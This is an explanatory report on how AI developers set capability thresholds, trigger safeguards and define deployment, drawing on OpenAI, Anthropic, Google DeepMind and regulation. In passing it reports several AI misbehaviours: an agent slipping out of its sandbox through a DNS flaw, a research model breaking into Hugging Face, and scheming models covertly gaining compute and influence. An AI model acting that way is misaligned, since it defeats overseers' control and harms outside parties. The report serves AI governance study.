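# How AI developers label model capability and decide when safeguards apply

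## What are capability labels, and how do they trigger safeguards?

A capability label is an AI developer's finding about how advanced a model's dangerous abilities are, on a scale the developer wrote beforehand. Developers label frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to work out which protections each model needs. For example, in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI labelled its model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a label it had given no earlier model. OpenAI meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

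The scale is part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks differ a good deal in wording, but most use the same conditional rule.

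### The conditional rule

A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before taking a specified step. That step is usually releasing the model, though it can also be using it widely inside the company or starting the next stretch of training.

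OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. When a model reaches the lower one, "High", OpenAI promises to have suitable security during development and not to release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

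The rule is common but not universal. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Eight policies have both a threshold and a condition for halting release, while the policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has neither. The commitments also vary in strength. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk, while Amazon commits to apply "appropriate safeguards".

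Developers could base the rule on computing power or risk instead of capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, compares these options. Computing power, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easy to measure, but better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and some large models have only harmless abilities. A risk threshold would state how likely a given amount of harm may be, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Aviation has decades of data on how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely connected to harm than computing power is. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold can miss how people will use a system after release.

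### Two labels and three kinds of safeguard

The safeguards a developer must apply depend on both the model's capability label and what the developer is doing with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In the conditional rule, the capability label is therefore X and the stage is Z.

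Safeguards differ according to where the harm would come from. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people who want to do serious harm with the model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers that flag suspicious ones, check customers' identities, and ban accounts. Developers usually do several of these at once because each sometimes fails. Anthropic's policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the other three.

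Misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. The developer might cut off internet access, withhold passwords, log everything the model does, have a second AI system watch it, or require human approval for its actions. OpenAI also accepts the argument that a model lacks the autonomy to carry out severe harm by itself. In that case a test result replaces a safeguard, so the protection depends on the quality of the test.

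Security controls protect the developer's systems and the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so misuse safeguards help little after a theft. Most of the controls are common in corporate security, such as encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

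Some thresholds call for only one or two of the three kinds. At High, OpenAI asks for security controls in every area it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). It asks for misuse safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and specifically asks for misalignment safeguards only in cybersecurity.

### One model through the gates

Suppose a developer working under OpenAI's 2025 rules is training a model called Heron. The developer's forecasts suggest that Heron could pose a severe risk even before release, so it tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training.

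The testers want to see everything Heron can do, because a determined attacker would try to use all of it. They use the strongest settings and the best supporting software they have, and a version of Heron that almost never refuses a dangerous question. Automated tests then cover the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to acquiring materials to release. For each test, the company has set in advance a score that suggests Heron may have reached the threshold, and Heron exceeds that score.

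That score is not yet a label. Staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership. The group can decide whether Heron has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside biologists. Suppose it asks for a review, and the biologists confirm that Heron gives meaningful help to novices. The group then finds that Heron has reached High in biology.

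Security controls apply immediately, while Heron is still in development. Misuse safeguards are not required until external deployment, and the biology rule does not stop the company's own staff from using Heron without them before then. When the company wants to release the model, staff write a second document, called a Safeguards Report. It lists each way Heron could contribute to severe harm, the measure that addresses it, the evidence that the measure works, and the risk that remains. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose a narrower release, such as access for fewer customers. The chief executive or a delegate receives the group's recommendation and makes the decision, but can also decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision, but in this example Heron goes on sale.

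The safeguards required depend largely on the capability finding. If the tests had placed Heron below the High threshold, the group could have recommended no further action, and the High safeguards would not have been a condition of release. If the group had found Critical capability, the company would have had to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Two versions of Heron on either side of the High threshold might differ very little in what they can do, yet the developer would have quite different obligations for each.

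### How high the bar lies

All of these thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A fraud that takes ten million dollars from its victims is more than ten thousand times too small to meet this definition. OpenAI set the level this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms.

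Severity is also only one of five conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. The harm must have a plausible path, the capability must be measurable, the harm must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, although the company still prohibits the use of its products for political manipulation. A model without a label may therefore still do considerable damage of an ordinary kind. Some companies use different criteria. Cohere's policy, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes, all of which can be serious at a far smaller scale.

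### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. According to the passage METR reproduced in its March 2025 edition, OpenAI graded each model from low to critical with its safeguards in place, and could release only models graded medium or below and continue developing only those graded high or below. Version 2, which OpenAI presented in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the two lower grades. OpenAI also stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now considered flawed. Since then, an OpenAI label has described what a model can do before safeguards, and the company judges the safeguards separately.

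Google DeepMind had a framework by August 2024, when METR compared it with the other two. At the AI Seoul Summit that May, sixteen companies had already agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. In both March and December 2025, METR counted the same twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It left out similar documents from IBM and Samsung. In December, METR newly credited xAI with conditions for halting a release and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development. Seven policies included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, the same number as in March.

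Developers adopted this practice voluntarily at first, but the law now requires some of it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. OpenAI addresses its regulatory obligations in a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

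The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's log lists eight versions up to May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own document. By then, the company had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has also begun to argue for an earlier step Z. Its 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. By 30 November, the company wanted developers across the industry to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems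 at all, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### The developer as judge of its own model

Through all these revisions, the developer has continued to write the thresholds, run the tests, and bear the cost when a test points to a higher label. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has also complained about the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

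Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to do this as an open question. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but its label rested partly on the opinion of its own staff.

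An honest developer can also misjudge what its model can do. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The critic ailabwatch had already objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the April 2025 version, though clearer than the old one, was hardly a commitment, because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It is unclear how far anyone else can rely on a label when the developer sets the threshold, measures the model against it and bears the burden of adding safeguards if the model crosses it.

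## When does a model count as deployed?

Most safeguards take effect when a developer deploys a model, so their timing depends on what counts as deployment. In ordinary speech the word means release to the public, but developers, lawmakers and researchers use different definitions. A model that a company's engineers use every day counts as deployed under only some of them.

### OpenAI's three stages

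OpenAI distinguishes three stages. A model enters the second when it leaves the sandbox and the third when people outside the company can use it.

During research, OpenAI trains frontier models with no connection to the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a boundary around the cluster blocks traffic to the internet. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models look for ways through these barriers. It relies on containment at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

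The containment has failed at least once since the summer. On 20 September an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, sent questions from its training environment to an outside chatbot. It reached the chatbot through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

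Research also covers more than training and testing. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. The company cites this as a reason for strict controls, since its researchers sometimes run a model in far larger set-ups than any customer gets. Models at this stage also have not finished the safety training and reviews that OpenAI requires for release, and during training they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

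Internal deployment begins when employees use the model outside the sandbox, for instance in the staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, gives the same list. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

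Before taking the step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse in the same configuration that the public gets. For biology, this is earlier than its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires.

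External deployment requires further tests of alignment and safety. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also uses an automated system to attack the safeguards and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal deployment and check whether the model's behaviour has changed, so the weeks or months of staff use also serve as a test.

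The safety review between stages covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group sometimes examines the decisions made at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Occasional review is a weak check on internal deployment because outsiders, who would notice a public release, cannot see when a model moves from the sandbox to employees' computers.

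### How much internal use is enough?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the three stages by a year and a half, and its rule for internal use is less clear-cut. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as "significant agents deployed only internally" that substantially advance the capability frontier. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. An in-house agent that is only slightly better than its predecessor may therefore fall outside the framework, even if OpenAI gives it far more access and work.

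OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for a model with the High label in cybersecurity before "large-scale internal deployment", but gives no number of employees, agents or computing hours alongside that requirement. Suppose the company gives a model to fifty engineers, who each run two hundred copies. This is a small trial if measured by the number of people, but its 10,000 agents make it as large as the Navier–Stokes project. Whether the safeguards are required could therefore depend on which measure OpenAI chooses.

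In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to cover what it calls "large-scale internal deployments" as well as external launches. In these reviews, staff set out evidence that they have brought a model's risks down to a manageable level. The extension applies to models that reach the company's thresholds for AI research and development, where much of the danger would come from work done inside the company.

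Inc. Russia, relaying a report by the news site Axios in November 2026, says Anthropic told Axios that withholding a model from release does not make it safe, because risks remain when the developer uses it. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is consistent with that position, since a developer would most obviously use that ability in its own laboratory.

Researchers who study internal deployment define it more broadly than OpenAI does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Taken literally, this includes staff use of a model inside a sandbox. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes tools that are still in development and not yet in operation, and counts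 a model as internally deployed once it performs tasks and generates value within the organisation.

OpenAI treats the project in which 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes as research, but Kwon and Casper's definition would arguably make it a deployment, because the agents were doing work the company wanted done and a solution to a famous problem is worth a lot to an AI developer. An advantage of OpenAI's test is that staff can check whether a model has a route out of the sandbox, at least when the sandbox works. But under that test, a developer could use a model for more and more valuable work without ever reaching the stage at which the next review is due.

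### Experimental, preview and trusted access

Developers use several labels with no standard definition for releases that fall between in-house use and an ordinary product launch. They usually use "experimental" and "preview" to warn customers that the model may change or be withdrawn, and that customers should not build anything important on it yet. "Research preview" suggests that the developer wants to learn from how people use the model. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and it soon had millions of users.

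None of these words indicates how many people have access. All such releases are external deployment under OpenAI's three stages, and its Preparedness Framework makes no exception for previews. The framework can require a new assessment of a model already on sale if the company significantly changes the release conditions, for instance by letting customers train the model further or publishing its weights.

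A trusted-access programme limits the number of users. The developer checks who the applicants are and what they intend to do, then gives them abilities that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI runs one called Daybreak for defenders in cybersecurity and another called Rosalind for the life sciences. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of a tier called Daybreak Red. It planned to extend access to all approved customers of that tier over the following weeks. The model is labelled Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was labelled High. A narrow release can therefore involve a more dangerous model than a wide one, so the number of users is a poor guide to the capability label.

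Since September 2026, Anthropic has sold a single model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards on each. Testing the underlying model's capabilities without safeguards gives the same result for both products, but the safeguards have to be tested separately for each. It also makes little sense to ask whether "the model" is deployed, since the answer may differ between the two sets of safeguards. Someone comparing the products by name could easily assume Fable is a weaker model than Mythos, when the difference is in what Anthropic lets each customer do.

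### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The label "experimental" was central to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model under that label on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers, and within days to people with free accounts. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Critics objected that the public was already using one of the strongest models in the world but could not read how Google had tested it.

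In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She described an experimental release as a limited one, meant to collect feedback and improve the model before a full launch. She said Google had already done its safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

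Google published a short card on 16 April, two months before it declared the model generally available. The complaint continued in August, when sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

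Google's defence is partly convincing if, as the company said, it tested the model first, because a late report does not make a model more dangerous. It is also reasonable to want feedback before finishing a product. But Google's argument depended on the release being limited, and anyone with a free account could use the model. Someone could misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro as easily in April 2025 as in June, when the label was gone.

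### What the law counts as deployment

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying ...". The law excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can give a model to outside testers without deploying it. A company might also try to describe a public preview as evaluation, but it would have to argue that the preview's main purpose was to collect feedback rather than serve customers.

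By this definition, use by employees is not deployment, but California regulates it as "internal use". A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, so the term creates the same uncertainty as OpenAI's "large-scale".

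The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly, counting a developer's own use of a model except for training and evaluation. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, the amended act explicitly covers internal use, again without defining "extensively".

The European Union's AI Act uses terms from product law. "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model "on the Union market", and supplying it free of charge counts if the supplier does so in the course of business. Calling a model experimental does not change whether it meets this definition. Internal use can fall under "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use". This term applies to systems, meaning working products built around a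 model, so it can cover a staff assistant but not the bare model it is built on.

Kwon and Casper conclude that the European rules probably do cover much internal deployment, since the main exemption is for systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. However, an explanatory passage of the act suggests that a provider has not placed its own model on the market if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could dispute whether an agent that writes the code for its next commercial model is "essential" to that product.

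The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has the narrowest reach of the four. Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system externally, no matter how capable an in-house system is.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps across these four sets of rules. One is the uncertainty about scope in the definitions above. The limits of research exemptions are unclear, some definitions of deployment may exclude internal use, and companies set some of the thresholds themselves. A company may avoid a duty by describing its coding agent as a research project rather than a business tool.

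Another gap is that regulators tend to assess a product at a fixed point, typically its launch, but an in-house system can keep changing without anything resembling a launch. The developer does not need to divide it into numbered versions and can keep training it on company data, connect it to new tools and let it direct other AI systems. California and New York require quarterly summaries about internal use, but neither defines which changes call for an update before the next summary is due. The European rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but let the provider decide which changes are material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits continuous assessment but does not commit OpenAI to it.

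The third gap, and probably the hardest to close, is that regulators lack information. They can learn about a public model from user complaints, independent researchers' tests and press coverage, even if its developer doesn't cooperate, but they have none of these sources for an internal model. The federal bill would let regulators request code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information to exercise oversight and need oversight to get the information.

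Their paper, which is a reading of legal texts, shows that a developer could follow the wording of these laws and still tell regulators rather little about its most capable model. It does not show that any company has used these gaps to hide a dangerous system, though the lack of visibility it describes would make such a case hard to find.

### The case for governing internal use

In an April 2025 report, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They argue that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released.

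Their reasoning is mainly economic. Skilled AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers a developer employs. A company that can automate part of their work will improve its models faster, and the better models will then automate more of the work, so the leader's advantage grows with each cycle. At some point the company may prefer to keep its best model for itself rather than sell it to customers, some of whom are competitors. Rules that take effect only at release would then not cover the most capable systems.

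According to the report, two dangers follow even if the model has no outside customers. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. Such a model could gain access to computing power and influence over its successors before anyone noticed. Alternatively, the model might do exactly what the company asks, and a handful of people could build up economic or political power without the public or the government knowing.

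Kwon and Casper also point out that researchers at AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request, and that an internal agent may have permission to change code or start training runs. The same underlying model can therefore be riskier inside the company than on the market, even though its users are known employees.

Other industries offer precedents for acting earlier. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, among others, and found that risk assessments, restrictions and limits on internal access recur. Kwon and Casper mention nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site, and drug trials, for which companies must submit protocols before starting. The comparison is imperfect because regulators know roughly what to measure in a reactor, while there is no agreed test yet for scheming.

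The Apollo report makes five recommendations. Developers should extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before that use begins. They should set rules for which employees may use a model and for what purpose, and create two bodies to supervise internal deployment. They should give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment, much as the public gets one at release. They should also draw up emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

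The report's evidence is weaker than its argument. The report acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies deploy models internally, and that no public evidence shows whether companies scrutinise internally deployed models less. Some of the missing evidence may be published soon. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and it plans to publish a report that covers internal deployment.

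### Room to test unfinished models

Developers have a serious objection to treating every use of a model as deployment. Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and the safeguards in early versions are often unfinished. If a company had to prove a model was safe before its researchers could run it, they could never gather the proof. Lawmakers have accepted much of this argument, which is why California excludes evaluation from its definition of "deploy" and the European Union exempts scientific research.

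OpenAI makes a related argument about internal deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. While employees had limited access to it, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action instead of judging each step alone, then restored limited access. "Pre-deployment evaluations remain essential, but deployment reveals behaviors" that they miss, the company said in a statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand.

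The episode is good evidence for running a limited staff trial before release, but poor evidence for leaving such trials unreviewed. The trial went well because few people had access, the company was watching, and it could withdraw the model quickly. If a company had given a new model to all its employees on the first day, the same failures would have done much more damage before it learned about them.

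A model can harm outsiders even at the research stage. The model chiefly responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that took effect at external deployment, or when employees took a model out of the sandbox, would not have applied to it. A month after the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

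The developers' objection therefore supports a lighter, faster review for research, with tight containment instead of the evidence a release would need. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning begin to set out what such a review should contain, but they do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer that followed them would have documented the risks of the training run but would still need a separate review before its employees started using the finished model.

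## What must a model be able to do to reach each threshold?

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force because OpenAI has not yet published the rewrite it announced in August 2026. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they work in, but it gave no new thresholds, and none had appeared by 1 December. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still using Version 2's two levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber.

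In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework again before it had one. But it then labelled Astra Critical using the old wording.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that creates a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". It defines both thresholds separately for each of the three areas it tracks.

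In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which would include a biology graduate but probably not a random member of the public. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class US health authorities use for anthrax and smallpox. It also reaches Critical if it can operate laboratory equipment through the whole process of making a regulated biological threat without human intervention, even if the threat isn't new.

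The High and Critical definitions concern different users, so a model could meet the text of Critical without meeting that of High. For example, a model that assumes specialist knowledge could help a virologist a great deal and a novice very little. A company that tested such a model only with novices would miss that it met the Critical definition.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI is concerned that this could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

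A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but "without human intervention", it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

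The self-improvement thresholds are based on how much a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because this effect depends partly on the staff, a model whose abilities would justify the label could still fall below the threshold if engineers have not yet learned to use it well.

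Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two indicators for it. The early one is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI does not say whether the agent must beat a typical researcher or the best one. The late indicator is more exact. Developers must achieve a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. If "several months" means twelve weeks, the company would have gone through three generations, or sixty weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm that the indicator had been met.

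### The 2021 baseline

To reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology, a model must give novices "counterfactual" help, meaning that it lets them do something they could not have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline, which includes search engines, scientific databases and early language models but not ChatGPT, strongly affects whether a model reaches the threshold.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult planning task. Ten succeed with the tools of 2021, 40 succeed with the best AI models already on sale, and 42 succeed with a new model. The new model produces 32 more successes than the 2021 tools but only two more than its competitors. OpenAI's threshold is based on the comparison with 2021, so the model could reach High even though it adds almost nothing to what novices can already buy.

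Because OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, someone will eventually notice if small increases add up. If it compared each model only with the one before it, five models in a row could add six successes each, 30 in total, without any single step looking meaningful.

The disadvantage is that the finding does not show how much risk a particular release adds. OpenAI considers models already available from other developers in a separate step, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The baseline also gets harder to reproduce each year. A control group today would need a version of the internet without AI-written search summaries, and some participants would have learned biology with a chatbot's help.

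Only the High threshold in biology uses the baseline. The Critical threshold in biology has no year attached, and High in AI self-improvement uses 2024. High in cybersecurity refers to undated "existing bottlenecks". If attackers already use AI to get past a bottleneck, a company could argue that its next model doesn't remove it because it is already gone. The company could not argue this for High in biology, where the comparison is fixed.

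### One test result, two labels

Whether a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity can depend on single words in the threshold's definition. Suppose OpenAI tests Heron, the invented model from the first section, on laboratory copies of twelve systems used by hospitals, banks and power companies. All twelve have the latest security updates. Heron finds previously unknown flaws in five of them and builds working exploits, some for minor flaws and some for severe ones. In two of the five cases, an engineer steps in once to restart a crashed tool and tell Heron to drop an unpromising lead.

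A strict reader could reasonably conclude that Heron has not reached Critical. "Many" could mean a large share of the critical systems in use. "Hardened" could require the alarms and security staff that protect a real hospital or bank, and the laboratory copies have neither. "Without human intervention" would rule out the two cases in which the engineer helped, leaving three exploits against undefended systems. Heron would still be High, because it automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use.

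Someone who reads the threshold more loosely could conclude from the same result that Heron reached Critical. Five critical systems might count as many, because an attack on even one could do so much damage. Software with up-to-date protection is hardened in the ordinary sense of the word. The engineer helped once in each of two cases and did not direct the work. Neither reader can use the second condition for Critical to settle the question, because the testers chose the targets and never asked Heron to plan a campaign given only a goal.

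When OpenAI labelled Astra, it leaned towards the looser reading. Its summary of the threshold replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for occasional help. The expert-led tests it described involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two products are hardly many, although products of this kind can run on a very large number of machines. GPT-6 Cyber raises a similar question. According to NDTV, OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, all in a single piece of software, the Linux kernel, which is the core of a widely used operating system.

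For Astra, the looser reading led to more caution, and OpenAI deserves credit for that. But its framework does not commit it to the same reading next time, when a Critical label might come at a worse moment for the company. In April 2025, ailabwatch was already moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, because cybersecurity was the only area in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. A narrow reading of the cyber definitions could therefore also reduce protection against a model's own unauthorised actions.

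OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 adds to the confusion. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for cybersecurity and biology largely repeat the High and Critical definitions, but with examples. One Tier 3 example in cybersecurity is "autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities", which leaves out the full definition's reference to many systems. Placing Heron in the higher tier would therefore be easier to justify with this example than with the full definition.

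The two documents also define harm differently. The legal one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet OpenAI uses nearly the same descriptions of ability in both. It would be surprising if a model needed the same abilities to cause harm at two such different scales.

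### How the other developers draw the line

The table below compares shortened definitions of the thresholds. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 edition of its framework, Anthropic's from version 3 of its policy (effective February 2026), and xAI's from its August 2025 framework.

| Company and level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Automates operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Has the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 |
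| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat by itself | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems by itself, or carries out novel attacks from a bare goal | Works as a superhuman research agent, or cuts a generation of progress to a fifth of its 2024 time for months |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps capable teams make new and far more destructive ones | No threshold in version 3 | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, leading research teams |
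| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automates the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost, or has substantially accelerated AI progress |
| xAI | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same limit, where the restricted queries cover cyberattacks | No numerical limit |

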